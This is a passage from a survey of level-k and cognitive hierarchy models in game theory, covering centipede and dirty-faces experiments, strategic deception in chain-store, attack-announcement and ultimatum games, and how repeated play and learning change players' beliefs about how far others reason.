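Schipper and Zhou have a stronger objection to the starting belief. They argue that assuming players know the true proportions of the lower levels is partly an equilibrium assumption, since players could plausibly have learned them only through experience. So they suggest using the cognitive hierarchy in familiar settings and strong level-k in new ones. This is a fair criticism of a model meant largely for unfamiliar games, although a player new to a game has no better reason to be certain that her opponent is at level k−1.

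### Playing live or planning ahead

In experiments that use the strategy method, people choose their plans in advance instead of playing move by move. Both formats have the same possible equilibrium outcomes, but in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy they can lead to different choices.

In live play of the four-move centipede game, a level-0 Ben, who chooses at random, passes at move 2 half the time. With the strategy method, he picks at random among three plans (take at move 2, take at move 4 or never take), so he passes at move 2 two-thirds of the time. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that Ben is a strategic player under the strategy method than in live play.

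At c = 0.75, this is enough to change a level-2 Ann's choice. When she plans ahead, she estimates that a Ben who passes at move 2 has a 31 percent chance of being at level 0. Passing at move 3 is then worth 2.52, slightly more than the 2.50 from taking, so she plans never to take. In live play she puts that chance at 25 percent and takes at move 3. With an average level of 1.5, 65 percent of live games end by move 3, compared with 39 percent of games with advance plans.

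The difference in evidence between live play and advance plans grows in longer games. In a ten-move game, a random opponent passes at his first four opportunities one time in 16 in live play, but one time in three if he chooses a plan in advance. Lin and Palfrey prove that the lowest level at which a player takes by any given move is never higher in live play than with advance plans. This holds for every game length and every distribution of levels.

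In their 2022 version, Lin and Palfrey attributed the difference to people who plan ahead seeing no moves and so relying on their initial beliefs. Battigalli (2023), in *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, attributes it entirely to how the model treats random players. When Ann plans what to do at move 3, she already takes into account that she will reach it only if Ben has passed.

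The prediction depends on how many plans a random player chooses from. A complete plan for Ben also covers what he would do at move 4 if he had taken at move 2, even though the game would already be over. Ben therefore has four plans, and in two of them he takes at move 2. The usual strategy method merges those two into one. If random players chose among all four with equal probability, the model would predict the same behaviour in both formats. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, concludes that the model gives no theoretical justification for the usual method.

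### A test with four centipede games

Lin and Palfrey tested their prediction on data from an experiment by García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík. In the live treatment, 352 people each played one of four six-move centipede games. Another 151 people chose plans in advance, without feedback, for 16 games that included those four. The live players repeated their game ten times, so Lin and Palfrey used only their first round.

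In the table, the Mann–Whitney test checks whether live games tended to end earlier, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the two distributions of endings. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

| Game | Total payoff | Model's prediction for live play | Result in live play | Mann–Whitney p | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
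| 1 | grows | ends earlier | ended earlier | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| 2 | constant | ends earlier | ended earlier | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | goes up and down | depends on the distribution of levels | ended slightly later | 0.762 | 0.940 |
| 4 | goes up and down | ends earlier | ended slightly earlier | 0.084 | 0.653 |

Lin and Palfrey count all four games as consistent with the model. Game 3 adds little support, because the model allows a difference in either direction there, and the evidence from game 4 is weak. Games 1 and 2 show a clear effect in the predicted direction, but people may also take earlier in live play for reasons unrelated to levels, such as the temptation of money within reach. Versions of quantal response equilibrium and cursed equilibrium for games with several moves also predict that the format matters.

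These results also do not show that people are naive in the level-k sense. The predicted effect depends on a player's belief that some opponents choose at random, and she could hold that belief while accepting that other opponents reason as far as she does.

### Dirty faces

Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, extends the model to games in which players also have private information, and tests it with an old logic puzzle. Ann and Ben each have a clean or a dirty face, and each sees only the other's. They hear that at least one face is dirty. In each period, each player either waits or claims to have a dirty face, and the game ends as soon as someone claims. A correct claim earns money, a false one costs much more, and waiting pays nothing. Gains and losses shrink each period.

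If Ann sees that Ben's face is clean, she knows that hers is dirty and should claim at once. If his face is dirty, she should wait. A rational Ben would claim immediately if her face were clean, so if he waits too, she can infer that hers is dirty and claim in period 2.

In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, Ben's waiting can never make Ann quite sure that her face is dirty, because a random Ben might have waited whatever he saw. Suppose that before the game each face has a two-thirds chance of being dirty and that the average level is 1.5. A level-2 Ann who sees a dirty face puts the chance that hers is dirty at 67 percent in period 1, 89 percent after Ben has waited once and 93 percent after he has waited twice. Each wait makes her more confident, but it also shrinks her reward and gives a random Ben another chance to end the game. A level-1 Ann is certain that Ben is random, so she learns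 nothing from his waiting and never claims. From level 2 up, higher-level players claim no later than lower-level ones.

Lin first fitted the dynamic model to data from an earlier experiment by Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan. The estimated average level among 42 people in two-player games was 1.269, and the model fitted significantly better than the original cognitive hierarchy. Lin then used this estimate to choose payoffs for a new experiment with 118 students at the University of California, Irvine. Sixty played live and 58 chose plans in advance. Each student played 12 games, two for each of six payoff settings, and each game had up to five periods.

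More than 80 percent of those who saw a clean face claimed at once in both formats. The difference appeared among those who saw a dirty face:

| After seeing a dirty face | Live play | Plans in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in period 2, if the game gets that far | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| Never claims | 13.9% | 36.7% |

The direction fits the model, but the share who never claim does not. With an average level of 1.269, the model puts about 36 percent of people at level 1 and predicts that they never claim in either format. This matches the share among students who planned ahead, but only 14 percent never claimed in live play. Unless the live group happened to contain far fewer level-1 players, some people learned from their opponent's waiting when the model predicts they would not.

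The six payoff settings provide a stricter test. In four, the model predicts that the share claiming in period 2 will be 3 to 7 percentage points higher in live play, but the observed differences ranged from 30 to 43 points. In a fifth, Lin chose the payoffs so that a level-2 player would claim in period 2 only in live play. The predicted difference was 31.15 points and the observed difference was 30.77.

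That match is much less impressive given the sixth setting, where payoffs shrink by only 5 percent per period. A level-2 player in live play should then wait for more evidence, and the model predicts that live players will be 18.93 points less likely to claim. They were instead 42.94 points more likely. The difference was between about 30 and 43 points in every setting and showed no sign of varying as the model predicts, so the close match in the fifth may be a coincidence.

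Lin also fitted a model that combines quantal response with cursed equilibrium, and reports that the dynamic cognitive hierarchy did significantly better in both formats. The observed differences were mostly much larger than predicted, so Lin suspects that other biases also contributed.

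## Can a deeper reasoner exploit a level-k player's beliefs?

A deeper reasoner can exploit a level-k player's beliefs by imitating a less sophisticated player. The level-k player never considers that an opponent at her own level or above might be acting simple on purpose. The false beliefs described so far cost players money even though nobody tried to create them. But in a game with several moves, an opponent who understands how these beliefs form can choose her early moves to produce the belief that suits her.

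### A chain store that picks a fight

Lin and Palfrey illustrate this with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. Possible competitors decide one after another whether to enter a chain store's market. If a competitor enters, the store either fights or cooperates. Everyone sees all earlier moves.

| Outcome | Competitor's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 3 | 10 |
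| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store cooperates | 4 | 4 |

By backward induction, the store never fights. It would cooperate with the last competitor, so it gains nothing by fighting the second-to-last to scare her off, and the same argument applies to each earlier competitor. All the competitors therefore enter.

Now suppose that 10 percent of players are at level 0, 15 percent at level 1, 60 percent at level 2 and 15 percent at level 3, with beliefs as in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy.

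- **Level 1.** A competitor expects the store to choose at random, so entering is worth 2 to her and she stays out. A store expects competitors to choose at random whatever it does, so it cooperates.
- **Level 2.** A store expects only competitors at levels 0 and 1, who take no notice of fights, so it cooperates too. A competitor thinks the store is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6. Entering is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so she enters. But if the store has ever fought, she is certain that it is at level 0, because a level-1 store never fights. She then stays out, however often it has cooperated.
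- **Level 3.** A competitor behaves like one at level 2, since she also knows of no strategic store that fights. A store, however, can see what a fight would do to level-2 competitors.

A level-3 store loses 4 now if it fights. If the next competitor is at level 2, she will then stay out, and the store will get 10 from her instead of 4. The store thinks that 0.60/0.85 of competitors, or about 71 percent, are at level 2, so it expects to gain 6 × 0.60/0.85, or about 4.24. This is more than it loses, so it fights. Lin and Palfrey's condition for fighting is that the store believes more than two thirds of competitors are at level 2.

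That condition includes only one later competitor, although the fight deters all of them. If ten remained, a share of about 7 percent would be enough, so the example does not depend on its unusual concentration of level-2 players. With the Poisson shares used earlier, a level-3 store would fight if at least three more competitors remained.

A level-2 competitor who sees the store fight the first entrant is certain that the store is level 0 and chooses at random. In fact, the store is three times as likely to be level 3 as level 0, because all level-3 stores fight the first entrant and only half of level-0 stores do. A level-3 store would cooperate from then on, since one fight is enough to fool everyone. Entering would therefore be worth 3.5 on average, but the competitor stays out and gets 3.

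Level-3 competitors make the same mistake. They fail to recognise the trick, even though they would have fought for the same reason if they had been running the store.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson explained such fights differently in 1982. In their model, competitors are unsure about the store's payoffs. A few stores prefer fighting, and an ordinary store may fight to pass for one of them. Competitors know it may be bluffing, but they stay out if the risk is too great. In Lin and Palfrey's example, everyone knows the payoffs. The store misleads competitors only about how far it reasons, and this works because they never suspect a bluff.

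### Lying about where to attack

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) studied deception through messages. His model draws on D-Day, when the Allies pretended to be heading for Calais and landed in Normandy. A sender announces where she will attack, and a receiver then chooses where to defend. Because messages don't directly affect payoffs and the players' interests are opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message in an ordinary equilibrium.

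Crawford added players with limited reasoning. Some receivers believe the sender's message and others assume the opposite. Some senders lie because they expect the receiver to believe them, and others tell the truth because they expect disbelief. All of these senders are confident of fooling the receiver, so they attack Calais, the more valuable target. The remaining players are sophisticated and know how common each type is.

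Suppose the sender gains 3 from attacking Calais if it is undefended, 2 from attacking Normandy if it is undefended, and nothing from attacking a defended target. If 70 percent of receivers believe her announcement and the rest assume the opposite, a sophisticated sender should announce Normandy and attack Calais, which earns her 2.1 on average.

Sophisticated receivers can change the sophisticated sender's choice of target. Suppose 30 percent of receivers are sophisticated, 50 percent are believers, and 20 percent assume the opposite of what they hear. If sophisticated senders are rare, sophisticated receivers defend Calais whatever they hear, because most senders attack there. The sophisticated sender now earns only 1.5 by attacking Calais. She earns 1.6 by announcing Calais and attacking Normandy, so she does that, as the Allies did. She beats the sophisticated receivers as well as the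 believers, even though defending Calais was a sensible bet for the sophisticated receivers.

If sophisticated players are common on both sides, these receivers can no longer count on an attack on Calais. Sophisticated players then randomise, and in Crawford's model this protects everyone from exploitation, including the believers. A naive player's losses therefore depend partly on how many other players are sophisticated.

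### Giving up a sure win

*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) reports an experiment on whether people exploit weaker opponents. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number her opponent has just removed.

Before each game, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. The player who goes first gets 500 points for winning, the player who goes second gets 200, and the loser gets 50 in either position. Someone who knows the winning method can ask to go second and take a safe 200, or ask to go first and hope the opponent makes a mistake. Going first earns more points on average if the opponent makes a mistake more than one time in three.

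At Ohio State University, 74 people trained by playing 12 rounds among themselves. In the first round 78 percent asked to go first, and in the last round 3 percent did. They then played eight rounds in a group that also included 80 newcomers, and Rampal told them each time whether their opponent had trained. The trained players asked to go first significantly more often against newcomers. The estimated effect, a probit coefficient of 1.18, would raise a 10 percent chance of asking to go first to about 46 percent. Newcomers' choices did not differ significantly between the two kinds of opponent.

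The table shows what trained players earned against newcomers. The last column follows from the average earnings.

| Rounds after training | Average when going second | Average when going first | Games won when going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 194 | 216 | 37% |
| 3–4 | 193 | 107 | 13% |
| 5–6 | 193 | 85 | 8% |
| 7–8 | 200 | 64 | 3% |

The trained players' low opinion of their opponents was reasonable in the first two rounds, when the gamble roughly broke even and the difference in earnings is not statistically significant. After that, their opinion was out of date because most newcomers had found the winning method, and going first was a costly mistake.

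In a second treatment, with 13 items, Rampal showed the 48 trained players how each opponent had just played against a computer that made no mistakes, instead of telling them who was new. They were more likely to ask to go first if the opponent had lost to the computer. This effect was about half as large, enough to raise a 10 percent chance to 24 percent, and it came mainly from trained players who regularly beat the computer. They guessed correctly whether an opponent had trained 45 percent of the time after seeing the opponent's first decision, and 62 percent of the time after seeing the whole game.

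These players exploited their opponents' weakness without creating any false beliefs, and level-k models do not describe that weakness. Even a level-1 player would use the winning method when she could, because a certain win is better than relying on a random opponent's mistakes. But in their first four rounds, newcomers who could have forced a win made a mistake 14 to 24 percent of the time with six to eight items left, and at most 6 percent of the time with two to four left. This suggests that they could see only a few moves ahead, and a model of limited foresight fitted the data better than a level-k model did. Trained players in a losing position most often removed a single item, which kept the end of the game as far away as possible.

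### Deceiving an artificial agent

Computer simulations can show deliberate deception more clearly, because the researcher knows exactly what each player believes. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, used software agents that each assume their opponent is one level below them. (They number the levels from −1, so their figures are one lower than those used here.)

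The agents play 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. A level-1 receiver considers three kinds of level-0 sender. One makes random offers, and the other two start near zero and offer more after a rejection, up to a limit. The receiver does best by rejecting low offers from the last two kinds until the offers improve. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts any offer from one.

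A level-2 sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the receiver would expect only from a random sender, and then cuts its offers sharply. The low offers do not expose it, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected. The receiver could not correct its mistake with Bayes' rule because it did not consider that the sender might be level-2.

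The same trick works in bargaining. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes buyers who use their choices to disguise what they want. For instance, they feign interest in an item they do not want so that the seller will offer the one they do want at a lower price. Suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret or ignore these signals.

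One more level of reasoning protects the receiver from this sender but creates a new weakness. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a level-3 receiver sees through the sender's pretence of randomness. It then deceives the sender by rejecting low offers as a more demanding receiver would. But it does badly against simple senders that raise their offers after a rejection. It expects only level-2 or truly random senders, so it mistakes these simple senders for random and accepts their low offers. Because it never rejects one, it never learns that a rejection would have raised the next offer. It also needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a level-1 receiver. The paper proposes this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, but its evidence comes from simulations, not patients.

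### Noticing that no explanation fits

A player may be able to tell that something is wrong without understanding the deception. Alon, Barnby and colleagues gave the receiver two tests to apply to each kind of sender it knows:

1. It checks whether the offers look typical of that sender. One method is to compress the series of offers with a standard file-compression program. A series that repeats itself too much compresses better than random offers should.
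2. It checks whether its total earnings fall within the range that simulated games against that sender would produce.

If a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no kind is left, the receiver concludes that none of its models fits its opponent and rejects every further offer. A strong level-k player cannot reach that conclusion, though even this receiver cannot tell how its opponent reasons.

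The threat works because the level-2 sender can predict it. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. In one setting, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

However, the defence costs the receiver money. If the tests are strict, a truly random sender often fails them by chance, and the receiver rejects money it could have accepted. Strict tests can also drive away a sender that insists on keeping at least half. Against a less demanding sender, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. No setting was best against every sender, so a receiver that does not know which sender it faces cannot choose the best one in advance.

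Deceivers can use the same defence. In a second game, Ann knows which of two payoff tables applies and Ben does not. They play 12 rounds, seeing each other's moves as they go but learning their payoffs only at the end. The table shows what Ben pays Ann in each round; negative numbers mean that she pays him.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1: Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1: Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
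| **Game 2: Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2: Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose they are in game 1. A level-0 Ann, who here expects Ben to choose at random, plays Top. A level-1 Ben infers from this that it is game 1 and plays Middle. A level-2 Ann therefore plays Bottom so that Ben will think it is game 2, play Left and pay her 4. But a level-3 Ben anticipates the bluff and plays Right, which earns him 2 per round. Ann keeps losing because she attributes his odd choices to random error.

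If Ann applies the first test, she notices that Ben's play fits none of the types she thinks he could be. She gives up her bluff and switches to Top, the row with the better worst case, without working out what Ben was thinking. Ben's best reply is Middle, which gives both of them 0.

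## Does repeating the game correct a level-k player's beliefs?

Repetition usually brings a level-k player's predictions closer to what others do, but it need not change her belief that they reason at lower levels than she does. If she stays at level k and her beliefs about how level-0 players act stay the same, experience can only shift probability among the levels below k. To predict players who reason at her own level, she has to raise her level or change what she expects from level 0. This matters for interpreting the evidence because, as Lin and Palfrey note, most laboratory experiments have subjects play the same game many times.

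### Two rounds of the guessing game

Take again the large group in which everyone is at level 2, and suppose the organiser announces the first average, 22.2, before a second round. No mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents would produce an average that low. The closest a level-2 player can come to explaining it is to believe that everyone else is at level 1. In the classic model she already believed that, so she writes 22.2 again.

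The table compares this with the two ways out, assuming that everyone in the group makes the same change.

| | Average she expects | Her guess (and the true average) | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Round 2, nothing changes | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Round 2, she moves up to level 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Round 2, level 0 repeats the last average | 14.8 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

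In the third row she has noticed that the others were at level 2 and responds to that. In the last row she remains at level 2 but thinks that a level-0 player copies the previous average instead of picking at random. Either change makes her error smaller in absolute terms, but she still expects an average one and a half times the true one, as in round 1. This is because she has learned what the others did last time but overlooks that they have learned the same about her.

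An observer can easily confuse the two routes. Someone who writes 14.8 in round 2 could be a level-3 player who starts from 50 or a level-1 player who starts from the round 1 average of 22.2. Whether levels seem to rise with experience therefore depends on which starting point the analyst assumes.

### Nagel's later rounds

Nagel's subjects played four rounds and, as Gill and Prowse (2016) mention in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, saw everyone's numbers after each one. Guesses fell steadily when the target was one half or two thirds of the average. But when Nagel counted steps down from the previous round's average, the number barely rose, and most people still went no more than about two steps. She suggested a simpler explanation that involves no beliefs about levels: people who had gone too low relative to the previous average went down less the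 next time, and people who had not gone low enough went down further.

Falling guesses are thus poor evidence of deeper reasoning. If everyone in the two-thirds sessions had guessed two thirds of the previous round's average in every later round, the average would have fallen from 36.7 in round 1 to 10.9 in round 4 without anyone moving above level 1.

Dale Stahl (1996) analyzed Nagel's data with a model in which players learn which rule to use. Each rule corresponds to a level, and a rule becomes more attractive the more it would have earned in the past. In the group above, a level-3 player would have won the first round, so level 3 becomes more attractive. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, list Stahl's paper among several that found a shift to higher levels with experience, and they find the same. A player who learns this way can move to a higher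 level without considering how far the others reason, so her belief about them may be as wrong as before.

### Counting what opponents do

In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013), players move to higher levels because they learn about their opponents. The model's main application is the centipede game, where level 0 always passes and a level-k player takes if the game reaches one of its last k moves.

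Each player begins with the classic belief that all her opponents are exactly one level below her. This first guess has a weight of β, as if she had already met β opponents of that kind. After every game she adds 1 to the count for the level her opponent seemed to use. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, the working-paper version, give the rule as

Nₖ(t) = Nₖ(t−1) + 1 if her opponent in game t was at level k, and Nₖ(t) = Nₖ(t−1) otherwise

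Bₖ(t) = Nₖ(t) / [N₀(t) + N₁(t) + … + N_S(t)]

Here Nₖ(t) is the count for level k after t games, S is the number of moves in the game, and Bₖ(t) is the probability she assigns to meeting a level-k opponent next. She then picks the level with the highest expected payoff. The model keeps her beliefs fixed during a game, partly because updating them after each move would make second movers pass more often than they actually do.

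The counts can include any level, so a player can learn that some opponents are at her own level or above. She can still stay at her level if enough others are below it. In the four-move game from McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, Ann gets $1.60 if she takes at move 3. If she passes, she gets $0.80 when Ben takes at move 4 and $6.40 when he passes too. In this example, β = 0.25 and Ann starts at level 1, believing that Ben always passes. In the first game Ben takes at move 4, as a level-1 player would. Ann now gives level 0 a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, and level 1 a probability of 80 percent. Passing at move 3 is still worth $1.92 to her, so she remains at level 1 although she thinks that most opponents are at that level too. If Ben takes at move 4 again, the probability of level 0 falls to 11 percent, passing is worth only $1.42, and she moves up to level 2.

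After the first round, Ho and Su thus drop the naivety that defines the classic model. But Ann still assumes that her next opponent will act like those she has already met. If her opponents are all revising their beliefs too, hers will always lag slightly behind their play.

Ho and Su prove that everyone eventually takes at the first move, as backward induction predicts, but learning to do so can be extremely slow. Ann passes at move 3 as long as she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that Ben will pass too. With β = 1, it takes six games for level 1 to disappear, another 42 for level 2 and another 294 for level 3. Learning could be much faster if players forgot old games. It is also faster in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, where the total time roughly doubles from one level to the next instead of growing sevenfold.

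Subjects in the experiment played only nine or ten games. The table shows the model's log-likelihood with and without learning. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| | Caltech students | Pasadena City College students |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 200 | 362 |
| Estimated weight of the first guess (β) | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Log-likelihood with learning | −305.8 | −514.7 |
| Log-likelihood without learning | −312.3 | −514.7 |

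At Caltech, the estimates imply that level-1 players moved to a higher level after two games. Consistent with this, the share of four-move games that reached the last move fell from 40 percent in the first two rounds to 19 percent afterwards. At the second college, which the working paper calls Pasadena Community College, no players change level in the best-fitting version of the model.

This is modest evidence for learning about levels. The improvement at Caltech is statistically significant, but the first two rounds of the four-move game contain only 20 observations. In the six-move game, the model predicted that 17 percent of the first 20 games would end at the last move, and none did. The model's fitted error rate at Caltech is 29 percent. The published version adds two bargaining experiments in which the same model captures departures from backward induction.

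### Games with many players

In a guessing game with many players, a person who sees only the average cannot tell which level each opponent used. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* (Ho, Park and Su, 2021) combines the two routes from the table above. In adaptive learning, level-0 players adjust to past results, which changes what every other level does. In sophisticated learning, players at higher levels update their beliefs about how far their opponents reason and choose a new level in response.

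*Essays on Bounded Rationality in Games and Markets*, a Berkeley thesis, presents an earlier form of the model that allows levels between whole numbers. If level 0 averages 50, for instance, a guess of 27 in a large group corresponds to a level of about 1.5. In the thesis, the combined model described repeated guessing games better than any version with only one kind of learning, and it always converges to the choice that survives repeated elimination.

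Ho, Park and Su then compared three games using existing data. Both adaptive and sophisticated learning were significant in guessing games. Only adaptive learning was significant in a Cournot oligopoly, where firms choose how much to produce, so a fixed belief about levels with a moving level 0 was enough to describe the changes there. Only sophisticated learning was significant in an auction in which each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her. So improvement with practice in one game does not show that people are revising their beliefs about levels in another.

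Initial levels can still matter after people have learned to play an equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues argue that level-k models help predict where learning leads when that depends on the history of play. Two groups that begin at different levels may settle on different equilibria of the same game, and the players in each will then predict one another's behaviour correctly.

### Ability and experience

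Gill and Prowse studied how people's levels change in an experiment with 780 students at the University of Arizona. Each student first took a 60-question test of abstract reasoning. They then formed the students into groups of three and told the members of each group whether each member had scored in the top or bottom half of their session. The groups played ten rounds of a guessing game with a target of 70 percent of the average and a prize of $6 per round. After every round, members saw all three guesses.

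The two halves chose almost the same numbers in the first round, 42.9 and 43.6 on average, but differences appeared with practice. In the last two rounds, all three members chose 0 in 29 percent of cases in groups from the top half, compared with 15 percent in mixed groups and 13 percent in groups from the bottom half. In mixed groups, students from the top half earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds.

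To interpret these results, Gill and Prowse assumed that level 0 copies the group's last average and that each higher level chooses 0.7 times the number chosen by the level below. Some people stay at one level from round 2 to round 10, while others gradually move up by one. The averages below for rounds 2 and 10 are calculated from their estimated shares of each type.

| Student's score | Other two members | Average level in round 2 | Average level in round 10 | Share who move up |
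|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | both top half | 1.66 | 2.29 | 63% |
| Top half | at least one from the bottom half | 1.46 | 2.06 | 60% |
| Bottom half | at least one from the top half | 1.38 | 1.66 | 28% |
| Bottom half | both bottom half | 1.30 | 1.96 | 66% |

Levels therefore do seem to rise with experience, even counted from a moving starting point. The rise is slow enough to fit with Nagel's result. On these estimates, the average level in groups from the top half would have risen by only about 0.16 by round 4, when her experiment ended. (Her groups were larger and her targets different, so the comparison is rough.)

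The model allows people to move up levels but not down, so it could not have detected any fall in level. But a version in which nobody changes level fits significantly worse. It also does not explain why the earnings gap in mixed groups widened while the two halves kept choosing similar numbers on average.

Students from the top half reasoned further when their opponents were also from the top half. Across all rounds, their average level was 1.97 in those groups and 1.76 in mixed groups, a significant difference. Students from the bottom half averaged 1.63 when grouped together and 1.52 in mixed groups, but this difference was not significant. Gill and Prowse suspect that losing to more able opponents may have discouraged some of the bottom half from learning.

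Among 270 students who answered personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also used higher levels, though the effect of ability on choices was about 75 percent larger than that of personality.

Students did not reach the most profitable level of reasoning in ten rounds. Gill and Prowse simulated the earnings of each type and found that students could have earned between $4.59 and $7.75 more on average, depending on their score and group, by reasoning further. We would expect this shortfall if students kept underestimating one another, but also if they knew that the others were as clever as they were and could not work out how to respond.

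### Forecasts about the economy

Macroeconomists also use level-k beliefs to describe how households and firms form expectations. In *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets* (2019), Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning asked why a central bank's promise of low future interest rates has less effect than standard models predict. In their model, a level-1 household believes the promise but expects everyone else's income to stay on its old path, overlooking that others will also spend more and so raise incomes. A level-2 household expects the incomes that would result if everyone were at level 1. Farhi and Werning find that such beliefs, combined with limits on borrowing and insurance, greatly weaken the effect of distant interest-rate changes.

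Suppose that low interest rates raise income by 1 percent if people expect no change in income, and that each percentage point of growth they expect adds another half point.

| Level of the public | Expected rise in income | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.75% |
| Correct expectations | 2% | 2% |

If the policy lasts eight quarters and people stay at level 1, they make the same mistake eight times, even though the government publishes the income figures. That is plausible for a quarter or two after an unfamiliar announcement but hard to believe for two years. If people instead treated last quarter's income as the new level 0, a level-1 public would expect 1 percent in the second quarter and get 1.5. Its forecasts would improve exactly as if it had moved up a level, so researchers could not tell from income data alone whether people had updated level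 0 or begun reasoning at a higher level.

### What would a player have to see?

Feedback can teach a player that others reason at her level only if she already considers this possible. Even then, she can learn little from an average. If she expected an average of 33.3 and it was 22.2, everyone may have been at level 2, or two thirds of the group may have chosen 33.3 and the rest 0. In small groups, one unusual choice can also obscure the others. If two members of a group choose 10 and the third chooses 100, the average is 40. Gill and Prowse recorded 106 choices of 100, perhaps made out of frustration or to pull the average up.

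Seeing every number helps, but a player still can't tell from a number where the person who chose it started reasoning. In the centipede game, if Ann takes at move 3, she can't even tell whether Ben would have taken or passed at move 4. Ho and Su suggest that she would then divide her new count among all the levels that fit what she saw, in proportion to the weight she already gives each. If she considers no other levels possible, her beliefs stay the same however many games she plays. She learns that her opponent was ahead of her only if he takes before she does.

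Feedback is least useful for correcting beliefs once a group has reached equilibrium. If everyone wrote 0 in the last round and level-0 players copy the last average, players at every level write 0 again. A level-2 player then predicts the others' choices perfectly but is still certain that they are all at level 0 or 1, and no later round will give her a reason to doubt it.

Showing players one another's forecasts would help much more. If a level-2 player learned after the first round that the others had also expected an average of 33.3, she would know that they had reasoned just as she had. She would still have to predict how they would use the same information in the next round.

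## Which models let a player believe that others reason as far as she does, or further?

Several models let a player believe that her opponents reason as far as she does, or further, but each has a drawback. If she may believe that some opponents are her equals, the analyst usually has to solve for her choice and theirs at the same time. Models that avoid this either predict little about what a deeper-reasoning opponent will do or don't use levels at all.

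### Any belief about lower levels

The mildest change still requires a level-k player to believe that her opponents reason at levels 0 to k−1, but lets her hold any belief about how they are spread over those levels. Strzalecki (2014) made this change in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, and Liu and Ziegler's downward rationalizability later did the same. Two players at the same level may therefore hold different beliefs.

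So much freedom could make the model useless for prediction. But Strzalecki shows that a large class of beliefs leads to the same outcome in the electronic mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. Two generals, Ann and Ben, decide separately whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be weak or strong. Only Ann learns which. If the enemy is weak, her computer emails Ben's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, and each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. In Strzalecki's version, each general gets a payoff of 1 from a joint attack on a weak enemy. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, gets −2, and one who stays put gets 0. Attacking a weak enemy is therefore better than staying put only if the other general attacks with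 a probability above two thirds.

In standard theory the generals never attack, however many messages they exchange. If Ben has sent none, the enemy is probably strong, so he doesn't attack. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, her message is slightly more likely to have been lost than his reply. Ben has therefore probably sent none and won't attack, so she doesn't either. The same argument applies to Ben after one message, to Ann after two, and so on. Rubinstein doubted that real people would reason like this after a long exchange of confirmations.

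Suppose level-0 generals always attack. In the classic model, each level adds one more step of Rubinstein's argument. A level-10 Ann attacks only after sending six messages, and a level-100 Ann only after 51, so no number of messages is enough for every level. With cognitive hierarchy beliefs, an average level of 1.5 and messages that are rarely lost, two messages are enough for Ann at every level and one is enough for Ben. A level-5 Ben who has sent one message knows that an Ann at level 3 or 4 would not attack if she had sent only one. But he thinks few Anns are at those levels, so he puts the chance that she attacks at about 91 percent and attacks too.

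Strzalecki proves that some number of messages is enough for generals of every level to attack, as long as high-level generals put a weight of less than (2−ε)/3, or almost two thirds, on the levels just below their own. The result still holds if up to a third of the generals reason without limit and know how common such generals are. These generals believe that some others reason as far as they do, but they attack because they expect most opponents to be limited in how far they reason.

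The result depends on how often level-0 generals attack. Strzalecki's proof requires them to attack with probability above two thirds. If they attack only half the time, level-1 generals don't attack, and neither do generals at any higher level.

In an experiment Colin Camerer reported in 2003, people played a version of this game repeatedly. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. The number of messages people wanted before attacking then rose until it exceeded the maximum the design allowed. Strzalecki suggests that they had either revised their beliefs about one another's levels or begun to reason further themselves.

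### Equals in their true proportion

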